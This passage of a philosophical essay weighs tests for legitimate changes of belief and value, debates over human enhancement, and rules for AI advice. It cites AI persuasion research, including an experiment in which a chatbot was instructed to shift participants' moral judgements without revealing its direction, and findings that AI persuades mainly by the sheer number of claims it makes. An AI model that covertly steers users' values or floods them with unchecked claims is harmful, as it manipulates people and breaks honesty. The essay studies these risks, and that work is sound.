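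If Callard is right, the earlier self can approve a change it does not yet understand. But Elsa may have first visited the cult because she dimly sensed something good in it, in which case she approved in the same way. Daniel differs from her in that he could have stopped listening at any point, which approval in advance does not guarantee.

The earlier-self test is based on the idea that reasoning works outward from the values a person already has, so the discoveries that would surprise her most are the most likely to fail it.

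### Approval after the change

Under the later-self test, a change is legitimate if the person endorses it on reflection after it has happened. The reasoning is that someone who has lived with both sets of values is better placed to compare them. The convert and the parent usually pass, and so does most schooling, since adults are generally glad that someone taught them to read and to tell the truth before they could consent to it.

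The test fails for a person who has been conditioned without her knowledge, because conditioning that is thorough enough will always pass it. Suppose a government makes a restless woman content with her life, including with having no say in how her town is run, by giving her small rewards through the devices in her home. She never finds out. When the inspector asks, she says she is happy and would not want her old restlessness back. Her approval is not evidence in favour of the conditioning, because the conditioning produced it.

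A person may also not endorse a change of belief that came about honestly. A believer who loses his faith after years of careful study may wish he had never opened the books, even though nobody interfered with him, and he cannot go back to believing.

The test must also specify when to ask. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for ones that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not authentically theirs, or act against their values. They chose these categories because each can lead people to do things they later regret. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for such harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received approval more often than average. But some users who had sent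 messages written by the AI later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Immediate approval therefore seems to be a poor guide, and approval some months later a better one. Waiting does not help with the conditioned woman, because she will never have any regrets.

### Learning how it happened

Under the history test, a change of belief or value is legitimate if the person would not reject it after learning accurately how it came about. The philosopher John Christman gave the best-known version in 1991, as a theory of personal autonomy, and Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) reproduces its conditions. On Christman's account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her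 reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman's reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), extended the theory from desires to values and character traits.

Alfred Mele's best-known case against theories based only on a person's present state of mind, from a later book, is also a problem for the history test. Ann is a philosopher who works almost without rest and loves it. Beth is equally talented but, after long reflection, values many other things more. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace her priorities with copies of Ann's. Beth now thinks and chooses just as Ann does, but nearly everyone who hears the story feels that Ann's values are her own in a way that Beth's are not. Yet if Beth learns what was done to her, she may well be pleased, because she now cares about philosophy more than almost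 anything else, including how she came to care about it.

Christman's condition on self-reflection does not help, because the brainwashers left Beth's powers of reflection as good as Ann's. He could answer that Beth would have resisted if she had watched the process from the start. She surely would have, but that answer relies on the judgment of Beth as she was before the change, so it faces the earlier difficulty that some people would have resisted a change for the better.

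Christman admitted that hypothetical conditions are notoriously problematic, since accidental factors could affect what a person would have done. Beth, for example, might react differently to the file if she had a headache. He also noted that someone may love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the teacher who made it possible. Similarly, the grieving father keeps his new priorities but would give anything to undo what caused them. A court using the history test would have to decide whether to ask about the value or about the process that produced it.

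The test treats reasoning as self-scrutiny and assumes that a person can judge the origins of her values from a standpoint those origins have not already determined. Beth no longer has such a standpoint.

### Influence that survives disclosure

Under the last test, a change is legitimate if whoever brought it about could have told the person what they were doing and why without the influence losing its effect. The idea comes from definitions of manipulation as hidden influence. Alan Strudler, for example, proposed that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the target is unaware of how it works. A teacher can say "I am making you read this because I hope you will come to love it" without weakening the influence. The candidate who quotes scripture to distract voters from his record could hardly announce that purpose, so he fails this test, although he might have passed the test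 of reasons.

Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are counterexamples to the disclosure test, because they work even though everyone can see them. The drug in the water supply is a worse problem, since it might work just as well after the government announced it if people had nothing else to drink. A drafter can add that the target must have a real chance to refuse after the disclosure. This is a sensible repair, but the person who decides whether to refuse is the earlier self, who resists surprising improvements.

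Some kind acts fail the test too. A woman might arrange for a shy friend to overhear sincere praise of his work, knowing that he would dismiss it if he thought it was for his benefit. His confidence grows because of something true, but telling him about the plan in advance would have ruined it. The test also doesn't apply when there is no influencer, as with the father's grief. It assumes that reasoning is a shared activity, which people do well when nobody has anything to hide.

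### Six changes under five tests

The table applies the tests to six changes. All but one are cases from above. In the new one, parents and teachers bring up a six-year-old girl to be honest, partly by explaining and partly by praise and habit. Readers may dispute individual entries.

| Change | Responds to reasons | Earlier self would approve | Later self approves | Would not reject it on learning its history | Survives disclosure |
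|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The atheist's conversion | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | No influencer |
| The girl's moral upbringing | Partly | Too young to judge | Usually | Usually | Mostly |
| Daniel's love of jazz | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The father's grief | Disputed | No | Divided | Divided | No influencer |
| Becoming a parent | Partly | Cannot judge | Usually | Usually | No influencer |
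| Undetected conditioning | No | No | Yes | Depends how deep it went | Probably not |

Most people would want to allow the first five cases in the table and forbid the conditioning. The later-approval test comes closest to matching these judgments in ordinary life, but it allows the conditioning, which the guarantee most needs to stop. The test of reasons and the earlier-self test rule out the conditioning, but they would also cast doubt on the changes in the convert and the father.

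The choice of test also favours some societies over others. Clinics in Society B, where people choose to enhance themselves, collect consent before each change, so they already use the earlier-self test. Society D, which lives by inherited religious authority, would do badly under that test because its children cannot consent to their upbringing, but it would do well under the later-self test if its adults are mostly grateful for that upbringing.

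### Changes that never happen

All five tests examine a change that has taken place, so they don't apply to the other danger in Ammann's argument, that AI will block legitimate change. She argues that a society that keeps people from exploring new values wrongs them even if it never changes anyone's mind, because it takes away their freedom to shape their own lives. She also draws on John Stuart Mill, who defended such freedom by pointing to people's past moral mistakes.

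Ammann's main mechanism is value collapse, an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people put a number on something they care about, they start to notice only what the number measures. Teachers and students who watch grades may lose sight of curiosity, which grades capture badly. People normally improve a rough idea of what they want by noticing things that do not fit it, and a precise measure makes those things harder to notice. Ammann expects AI to strengthen this effect. A manager reading job applications may realize from an unusual one that the firm wants something it never listed, but software that scores applications against the list will pass over that applicant. Her character George asks an AI assistant for a new hobby. If it works from his existing preferences, it may never suggest one he would have to grow into.

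These examples illustrate a mechanism but do not show how common it is. Ammann accepts that explicit measures are often useful, and that AI might instead help people develop their values. But the examples expose a gap in the tests. Children in Society D hear little about other ways of life, and nobody can aspire to a life she has never heard of. As adults, they may endorse all their values and everything they know about how they acquired them.

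The believer who uses technology to make his own faith almost unshakeable is a harder case. He approves of the change before and after it, knows its whole history, and has hidden nothing from himself. The change passes every test except perhaps the test of reasons, yet it prevents nearly all later changes to his faith. Ammann's requirement that people stay able to correct their course would count against it, which is a good argument for adding that requirement to whichever test a drafter chooses. A monk also binds himself for life, but he can still come to doubt his vows and leave, while the believer has made such doubt almost impossible.

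### How often the tests agree

The table probably exaggerates the disagreement, because philosophers devised most of its cases as counterexamples to a test. A change of mind that comes from reading about a subject and arguing with friends normally passes all five tests, while one that a government causes by secretly drugging its critics fails most of them. Courts can rule on such cases without choosing a theory, much as doctors obtain informed consent every day although medical ethicists disagree about which influences are manipulative.

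Much of the remaining disagreement concerns changes that would never reach a court, because nobody is responsible for them. The father's grief is one example, and so is the atheist's conversion as described. If the guarantee forbids certain practices by governments, companies and other people, its enforcer does not have to decide whether a private change of belief or value was sound.

The tests also tend to give wrong answers in different cases, so an enforcer could treat failing any one test as a warning sign and investigate when a change fails several. In the table, only the conditioning clearly or probably fails three tests. Six hand-picked cases cannot establish a threshold, but the approach is similar to that of UN expert Ahmed Shaheed, whose four questions about manipulation are also meant to work together. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) similarly combines conditions,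 proposing that the values people develop alongside AI systems should remain coherent, grounded in good evidence, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) takes a similar practical approach to testing AI systems. It bases its measurements on a working definition of manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening the target's capacity to reason. The definition is usable, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

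Testing each change of mind separately is enough to justify a ban on the worst practices, which would be a considerable achievement. It is much less useful against gentle influence that continues for years and adapts to each person. AI makes that kind of influence cheap, and chatbots can already shift moral judgements, according to *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). Suppose an office steers a population using only true and relevant arguments. Each citizen responds to reasons, would have agreed to hear good arguments, is glad afterwards, and might not mind learning that an office had chosen them. Even an announcement might not weaken the effect, since the arguments are good. Every change of mind passes the tests, yet after twenty years the country believes what the office wanted. To find the fault, a court would have to compare the arguments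 citizens heard with the equally good ones the office left out, rather than examine citizens one at a time.

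## Unenhanced minds or permitted enhancement

Drugs, implants and genetic engineering could change citizens' brains directly, unlike an office that steers them by choosing which arguments they hear. Whoever drafts the guarantee has to decide whether the conclusions of people altered in this way still count as human reflection.

Under the strict specification, reflection by enhanced people does not count toward the guarantee. The guarantee holds only while people who have not been biologically altered, either to raise a mental capacity or to change their motivation, remain able to reflect on their values and revise them. Society A, which bans enhancement, follows this specification. It could have allowed enhancement and excluded enhanced people's opinions, but that would have created a class of citizens without a say.

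One argument for the strict specification is that unaltered humans are the only creatures known to have noticed and corrected their own moral mistakes, as they did when they abolished slavery. The specification also seems to let an inspector check compliance without a theory of good reasoning, because she only has to know who is unaltered.

### Finding the baseline

Society A's ban on enhancement, taken literally, covers school. Learning to read changes a child's brain for life and lets her follow arguments she would otherwise struggle to hold in mind. If the drafter replies that only biological interventions count, the law still bans iodised salt, which protects children's mental development in regions where the diet lacks iodine. The drafter might then exempt whatever restores normal function, but what counts as normal has changed. Scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries for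 much of the twentieth century, probably because of better schooling, food and health, so a person of ordinary ability in 1990 might count as enhanced by the standards of 1930. The drafter could fix the baseline at a particular year, but would have to justify the choice.

Notebooks raise a different difficulty. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. They compare three people who must judge whether shapes on a screen will fit into slots. One rotates the shapes in her head, one can press a button that rotates them on the screen, and one has a neural implant that rotates them as fast as the computer does. Tetris players already have the first two options. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes them about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the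 time to choose it, and about 1,000 milliseconds in their heads. They often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. They compare him with Inga, who remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks it up in his notebook. They hold that Otto believed the museum was there even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They point out that he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information in it, accepts that information automatically, and wrote it down because he had once consciously accepted it. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

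Many philosophers reject this thesis, but the drafter has a problem even if Otto's mind does not extend beyond his body. If Society A permits the rotation button and bans the implant, it needs a reason other than location, because the two do the same job. One reason is that other people can read Otto's notebook and check it for tampering, whereas he and his doctor might be unable to tell that an implant was corrupted. This is a good reason to be careful with implants, but it has little to do with biology, since it also applies to a sealed notebook but not to an implant that anyone could examine.

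Clark and Chalmers add that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. If so, a police officer in Society A who confiscates a device that a citizen thinks with, perhaps an AI assistant, comes close to violating the freedom the ban was supposed to protect.

### Habermas's argument about chosen genes

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave a reason for protecting unaltered biology that does not depend on finding a normal level of ability. His book *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) concerns parents who choose their children's genes. As reconstructed by Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, the argument runs roughly like this:

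1. Nobody chooses the genes of a naturally conceived child. They come from chance and lie outside anyone's control.
2. This lets people see themselves as the sole authors of their lives and as one another's equals.
3. Parents who select traits replace chance with their own intentions, and the child may grow up knowing that somebody designed part of her.
4. A child can later criticize her upbringing and reject some of it, but she cannot argue with her genome or undo it.
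5. Parents who prevent a serious disease can presume the child's consent. Parents who enhance her cannot, because they do not know what she will want.
6. Enhancement before birth therefore imposes one person's preferences on another, and may damage the sense of freedom and equality on which, for Habermas, morality itself depends.

The argument depends most on its second premise, which is hard to test. Several critics object that the premise exaggerates the effect of genes, since character develops from genes and environment together, and that psychological studies do not show the damage Habermas feared. Wienmeister thinks these critics misread Habermas. Habermas wrote that the change "would take place in the mind", however little genetic programming could actually determine, because the child would know about her parents' choice. On this reading, he is asking what kind of beings people want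 to be, which experiments cannot settle. But Wienmeister also sees that if the harm comes from the social meaning of the parents' choice, the contrast with upbringing in the fourth premise becomes hard to maintain. He adds that a community could decide that enhancement belongs to a good life and presume its children's consent to it. Habermas himself claimed to offer reasons for caution, not a conclusive moral argument.

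Some children might resent being left unenhanced. New Humanist's *Getting better all the time* asks whether people denied a modification that prevents cancer and heart disease would feel like victims of someone else's will. The example is a little unfair to Habermas, who allows the prevention of serious disease, but a child whose parents had refused her a better memory could make a similar complaint. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, grants that Habermas's objections resonate with many people but denies that they justify a prohibition.

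Even if every premise is true, the argument supports much less than the strict specification. According to Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, the argument is not an objection to people modifying their own genes after birth, and Habermas accepted that it would fail if an alteration before birth could widen a child's choices. It does not justify Society A's police prosecuting adults for buying implants. It is a bigger problem for Society B, whose law forbids imposing a change on another adult but does not mention children.

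### Agar on very large changes

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to the size of a change more than to its source. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he accepts modest enhancement but argues against radical enhancement, which raises important human abilities far beyond what is possible for people today. He holds that value depends partly on the kind of being who does the valuing. Human beings rightly care about human friendships, games and stories, which may mean little to a creature with vastly greater powers. Such a creature may have good things of its own, but a person who became one would lose much of what she had reason to care about.

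For the guarantee, Agar's view would mean that radically enhanced people might reflect superbly on values that are no longer ours. One reply is that children also lose interest in what they once loved, and we don't think it bad for them to grow up. Agar could answer that adults already live the life a child grows into and can vouch for it, whereas nobody has yet lived as a radically enhanced person. I think this difference matters, though less once a few people have made the change and can report on it. His threshold for radical enhancement is also vague, and many modest improvements can add up to a radical one.

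### The reversal test on one capacity

Setting the baseline at today's level suggests that any change from it would make reflection worse. Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* offers a way to check whether that judgement rests on evidence or on attachment to how things are.

 

Bostrom and Ord (2006) begin with evidence that people favour whatever they already have. In one survey, California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those used to very reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their own service, and only 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable one.

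The test applies to someone who thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall. If she thinks lowering it would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Few levels can have that property, so she needs to explain why people happen to be at one of them. If she can't, status quo bias is a likely source of her opinion.

Consider the number of steps in an argument that an average citizen can follow without notes, and suppose it is seven. An official in Society A says that eight would make public debate worse, because people would get bored more easily and invent better excuses for what they already wanted. She would presumably not want to lower the number to six, since fewer citizens would then notice where an argument goes wrong. So she has to explain why seven is best. Bostrom and Ord examine four explanations she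 might try:

- Evolution may have fitted people to seven steps. But it did so for life on the savanna, and it selects for reproduction, which is different from good judgement.
- Changing over may cost too much, since schools and laws would need rewriting. But society pays those costs once and keeps the benefits.
- The consequences are uncertain. But they may also be better than anyone expects, and a group of early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or medicine.
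- Enhancement may produce different people instead of benefiting the existing ones. But this seems implausible for a small change, and most adults would think it foolish to lower their own intelligence by eating lead paint.

A second version of the test deals with all four at once. Suppose a chemical enters the water supply and will cut the average from seven steps to six. A safe gene therapy can permanently add one step, and most people would take it. Years later the chemical is about to clear, which will raise the average to eight. Almost nobody would want the government to add more of the chemical to keep the average at seven. But then an average of eight must be acceptable, and the citizens could have used the therapy to reach it without the accident.

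The argument is persuasive for a small gain in a capacity like this one, but not much beyond that. It compares only consequences, so it doesn't address the view that some ways of changing people are wrong in themselves. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best one than a narrow range. It is therefore a weak reply to Agar, and approval of eight steps is almost no evidence about eighty. The test also works poorly for equality, since a person who is now average would become unequal to others whether her abilities rose or fell.

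Motivation is harder still. Aristotle thought courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and someone who opposes both increasing and decreasing it is probably not biased. Parents and teachers have tried for centuries to bring people near the middle, which would explain why people are there. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test applies to fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord supposed, and that critics can meet its burden of proof in a way they overlooked.

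The test also does not settle what the guarantee should protect. The official may admit that eight steps would be better and still want to keep a familiar kind of deliberation until people understand the alternatives. That is a reasonable argument from risk, but she should then say what evidence would persuade her to go ahead.

### Capacity, motivation and the process of reasoning

The permissive specification drops the biological condition and counts deliberation by any kind of mind, provided that each adult gave free and informed consent to every lasting change and can still reflect on her values afterwards. Society B checks the consent, but whether people can still reflect depends on what they change.

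Some enhancements would raise cognitive capacities such as memory. MacAskill had these in mind when he called higher IQ strictly good, other things being equal. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that other things would be equal. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* summarizes their 2008 argument that scientific progress can endanger the species because human moral psychology has not kept up. People care far more about the near future and those close to them than about the far future and distant strangers, and they incline towards nepotism and xenophobia. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into moral bioenhancement, the use of biomedical methods to improve people's moral dispositions.

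The philosopher John Harris, Persson and Savulescu's most persistent critic, argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that the only reliable methods of moral enhancement, now and for the foreseeable future, are upbringing, education and forms of cognitive enhancement that work across a wide range of abilities. He also fears that moral enhancement could threaten freedom, which he locates in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. If we can be free even when our choices are fully determined, then a treatment that makes people do what they think good more often does not reduce their freedom. If freedom requires that our choices are not fully determined, then no treatment can be fully effective on a free person.

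The dilemma may work as a reply to Harris, but it doesn't address the main worry behind the guarantee. Someone can be wrong about what is good, and a drug that strengthens her resolve will then make her mistake more damaging. A drug that makes her care about different things raises a deeper problem, because she will use those new concerns to judge whether the drug was a good idea.

The two sides also argue about an imaginary computer called the God Machine, which predicts people's decisions and prevents them from carrying out atrocious ones. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, say that it would leave people extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies taking away the rest. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything can be a moral enhancement if it removes the possibility of choosing to try to be good. *Moral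 Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that, on one definition, the machine would not enhance anyone, because a would-be murderer might keep his motives and merely be unable to act on them. This makes the machine less of a threat to reflection than the drug, at least while it blocks only murders. The danger is that its makers could forbid the wrong acts, as Aristotle's neighbours might have done by building a machine that stopped slaves from running away.

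Enhancement could also improve moral reasoning without choosing its conclusions. Schaefer, in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, calls an enhancement direct if it aims at particular ideas, motives or behaviours, and indirect if it aims to make people more reliable at reaching the right ones, whatever those are. He opposes widespread direct enhancement because, like Mill, he values disagreement. Defenders of continued reflection already have reason to prefer procedural standards, so they should prefer indirect enhancement too.

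*Procedural Moral Enhancement* (Schaefer and Savulescu, 2016) lists six features of a competent moral judge that indirect enhancement would improve: logical competence, conceptual understanding, knowledge of relevant facts, openness to revising one's views, empathy, and avoidance of bias. The list is adapted from an early description by John Rawls. Education could develop all six, and biological methods might one day help.

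Schaefer and Savulescu's main test case is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Better logic might have made Huck act on that belief. Schaefer and Savulescu answer that the other improvements would have counteracted this, since more empathy would have shown Huck what Jim stood to suffer, and better knowledge would have undermined the racist claims behind slavery. They add that improved reasoning does harm only if people correct their inconsistencies in the wrong direction more often than the right one, and they see no good reason to think people do. This defence is plausible when all the improvements come together, but it would not cover a clinic that sold better logic without empathy.

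### What each list takes for granted

Schaefer and Savulescu try to avoid controversial moral assumptions and acknowledge the few they make. They define bias as taking irrelevant factors into account, so somebody must decide what is relevant, and they admit that people disagree about whether favouring one's compatriots is a bias. As a fallback, they count a factor as irrelevant only if the reasoner herself thinks it is, but by that standard a thoroughgoing racist is unbiased. They choose empathy over sympathy because sympathy would presuppose that we should relieve suffering. They also accept that their programme amounts to making people better philosophers, and the interpreters in Society D would probably have written a different list of what to enhance.

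| Permitted enhancement | View of good reasoning behind it | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| Longer memory, stronger logic | People reason well when they see what follows from their beliefs | Those who think the beliefs themselves are the problem |
| More empathy | People must grasp how a decision affects others | Those who think strong feeling distorts justice |
| Less favour for kin and compatriots | Good reasoning is impartial | Those who think family and country have special claims |
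| More openness to revision | Any conviction might be mistaken | Believers who hold some commitments beyond revision |
| More patience with tradition | Wisdom builds up over generations | Reformers |

Nobody seems likely to settle the dispute soon. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) sorts the arguments in 85 articles into six groups, one of which concerns whether people could ever agree on what moral bioenhancement should involve. Present methods are also far less capable than those under debate. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, stimulation is likely to shift some of a person's moral tendencies and leave others alone. A drafter could avoid choosing by permitting everything on every list, but buyers and clinics would then gradually make the choice.

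### Twenty approved steps

Society B relies on stepwise approval, a rule that allows each change if the person or society, as they are just before the change, approves of it. One of Ammann's readers objected that a long chain of approved changes can lead to a terrible outcome, and simple arithmetic shows how.

Attitudes to personal liberty could be placed on a scale from 0 to 100. At 0, people believe that officials may never override an adult's choices for the common good, and at 100 they believe that officials always may. Each generation accepts successors whose values lie within 5 points of its own. The founders are at 0 and their children are at 5, which the founders find regrettable but tolerable. If values keep shifting by 5 points per generation, the twentieth generation of descendants will be at 100 and hold the view the founders abhorred, even though every generation accepted the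 next.

More generally, if each step can cover *t* points, then *n* steps can cover *n* × *t* points, and the rule sets no limit on *n*. Approval of each step does not imply approval of the total change. A woman may accept her daughter's values, and the daughter may accept her own child's, even though the grandmother would reject her grandchild's. Twenty such steps would take about five centuries across generations, but a citizen of Society B who visited a clinic every year could take them in twenty years.

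Reaching 100 requires every step to go the same way, which is a worst case. Suppose instead that a society starts at 50 and each 5-point step is equally likely to go up or down. After twenty steps, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start is about 22 points, and the chance of ending 40 or more points away is roughly one in nine. But if each step has a 70 per cent chance of going up, the chance of ending at least 40 points higher is about 60 per cent. Such a bias could have ordinary causes, without anyone intending the result. Clinics may recommend whatever leaves customers content, employers may prefer agreeable staff, and an AI system that advises parents on choosing embryos may rate a cooperative temperament as an improvement.

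One remedy is to compare each generation with the founders. If nobody may move more than 20 points from them, a society reaches the limit after four steps in the same direction. This stops the drift, but it would also have stopped a society of slaveholders from becoming a society of abolitionists. A softer rule compares each generation with the one five steps earlier and allows a difference of 10 points. That cuts the maximum change from 5 points a step to an average of 2, so the society can still reach 100, but it takes nearly 50 steps. The comparison might work better as a trigger for public review than as a limit.

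A society could also keep a group of unenhanced reviewers who would have to agree to any new enhancement. They would serve as a reference point that, unlike a founding document, could answer questions. But they would grow up among enhanced people and might absorb those people's values without being enhanced themselves. They might also be unable to tell a mistake from an insight beyond their reach. So a power to delay a change and demand an explanation would suit them better than a veto.

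Another remedy is to require that every change be reversible. This achieves little by itself, because people with new motives, like the woman whose government secretly conditioned her, seldom want the old ones back. A stricter rule would return each person to her earlier state for a month, with her memories of the changed state intact, and then let her choose between the two. This would be fairly easy with drugs that wear off but impossible with genes chosen before birth. That is a reason to take Habermas's point about irreversibility seriously, even if one rejects the rest of his argument.

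Finally, someone might accept the drift as learning. Most people in 1700 would have been appalled by what their descendants believe about slavery, women and religion, and few of those descendants think anything went wrong. But they would feel the same way if something had. Two signs could help distinguish the cases. People who have learned something should be able to explain each change in their views to someone who hasn't yet made it, by pointing to a fact or argument that person missed. Communities that chose different enhancements should also tend to reach similar views. If each community instead ends up with the views its own clinics' enhancements favor, drift is the more likely explanation. The evidence will rarely be decisive, because people are good at inventing reasons afterwards and separate communities may share a bias.

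### Enhanced and unenhanced people in one debate

Most real societies would contain both enhanced and unenhanced people, who would have to make decisions together. If enhanced citizens judge better, someone will propose giving them more votes, and can use voting theory to argue for it. When a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and citizens judge it independently, the majority is most likely to be right if each vote's weight is proportional to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. If enhanced citizens were right 90 per cent of the time and unenhanced citizens 60 per cent, an enhanced citizen's vote would have about 5.4 times the weight of an unenhanced citizen's, and enhanced citizens could outvote everyone else once they made up about 16 per cent of the population.

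The assumptions fail badly for questions of value. Nobody knows how often anyone is right about them, and people who bought the same enhancement would probably make the same mistakes. Schaefer and Savulescu more modestly propose using their six features as additional criteria for selecting jurors, judges and members of ethics committees. Even this needs care, because officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Giving some people's votes less weight would also breach the influence condition for those people, however good the resulting laws were.

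Even if all citizens have equal votes, their debate may be unequal, because enhanced citizens may have reasons that others cannot follow. If the argument for a law has fifteen steps and most voters can manage seven, its supporters can often write it down and divide it into shorter pieces. Unenhanced people check long proofs this way, given enough time. This would not work for an argument that rests on an experience only enhanced people can have. Unenhanced people would have to trust the enhanced people's report of that experience or ignore it, much as the faithful in Society D must with their interpreters. A guarantee could require that an unenhanced person be able to check the case for any irreversible decision, using notes and patience. This would sometimes block a correct decision, and enhanced citizens might reasonably resent it.

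Unenhanced people would also come under pressure to change. Habermas saw that once parents can choose their children's genes, even a child whose parents did nothing can criticize them for the omission. Wienmeister cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow on a related problem. As enhancements steadily improve, earlier ones become obsolete, and each cohort of children is inferior to the next. Some pressure might be official. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* describes a debate over compulsory enhancement that grew out of Persson and Savulescu's claim that humanity must close the gap between its technical power and its morality. Pressure can also come from employers. A woman in Society B can sign a valid consent form at a clinic only because her employer has stopped promoting unenhanced people.

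Some critics quoted by Bostrom and Ord think that intelligence would lose its benefits if everyone had more of it, since no one would gain an advantage over others. Bostrom and Ord find this puzzling, and they are right about much of what intelligence does, because a cure for a disease helps people no matter who discovers it. But where the only gain is a competitive advantage, everyone has a reason to enhance and nobody ends up better off. The citizens might then sensibly vote to forbid enhancements that each of them would otherwise buy.

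## Access to AI advice

In Society C, everyone consults an AI before judging a moral question, but nobody is enhanced, so a rule about enhancement has no effect. The guarantee needs a separate rule about advice because a citizen's conclusions may depend on an AI adviser as much as another person's depend on an implant.

"AI advice" covers several different activities. Suppose the citizen is wondering whether it is wrong to eat meat. An AI system could play any of these roles in her thinking:

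- Source of facts: it reports how farms treat pigs and what a change of diet would cost her.
- Arguer: it makes the case for one answer.
- Questioner: it asks what she thinks, what she is assuming and how an opponent would reply, and it offers no view.
- Mediator: it reads what she and her neighbours have written and drafts a statement that most of them could accept.
- Authority: it tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes this because the AI said so.
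- Decider: it settles the matter itself, for example by changing the law. A handoff gives AI systems this role for questions of value in general.

Whether an AI adviser acts as an arguer or an authority depends partly on the person it advises. It is an arguer if she checks its argument against what she knows, and an authority if she accepts the conclusion without reading the argument. An inspector who examined only the software could not tell which role it was playing.

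A drafter can forbid each role, permit it, or require that everyone have access to it. Society A forbids every role on moral and political questions.

### Facts and arguments

The case for requiring access to a source of facts is strong. People can't reconsider a view about farming if they have no way to learn what happens on farms, and the ability condition already assumes that they have the relevant information. But AI systems also persuade people by supplying facts.

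*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the attitude experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The table gives the results in points on the 0-to-100 scale.

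| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, against control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its entire lead over the coached debaters. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at detecting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things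 up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

This matters for the test of reasons, because a change of mind that depends on false claims fails that test. A drafter could require AI arguers to be accurate, but many political claims are hard to check. A limit on pace would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can count words and seconds without judging the content. But people who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, nearly 12 points lower.

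The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, AI raised donations to a children's charity by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable four and a half months later. These results are reassuring about a single conversation (the median length was 14 minutes), but they are weaker evidence about Society C, where people have such conversations every week for life.

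If AI systems are allowed to argue in public disputes and only one side can afford the best system, the other side may lose despite having the better case. Requiring equal access would help, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the systems could still decide which positions their models will argue for. A drafter could require suppliers to serve both sides of any question put to voters. Some companies would then have to provide advocates for positions they find repugnant, and a law that exempted them would have to specify which positions they could refuse to argue for.

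### A chatbot with a hidden direction

AI systems can also try to persuade people without disclosing it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues describe an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each rated eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After four of the ratings, they spent five minutes discussing the scenario with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, without ever stating the direction. After the other four, participants discussed a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each scenario again right after the chat, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

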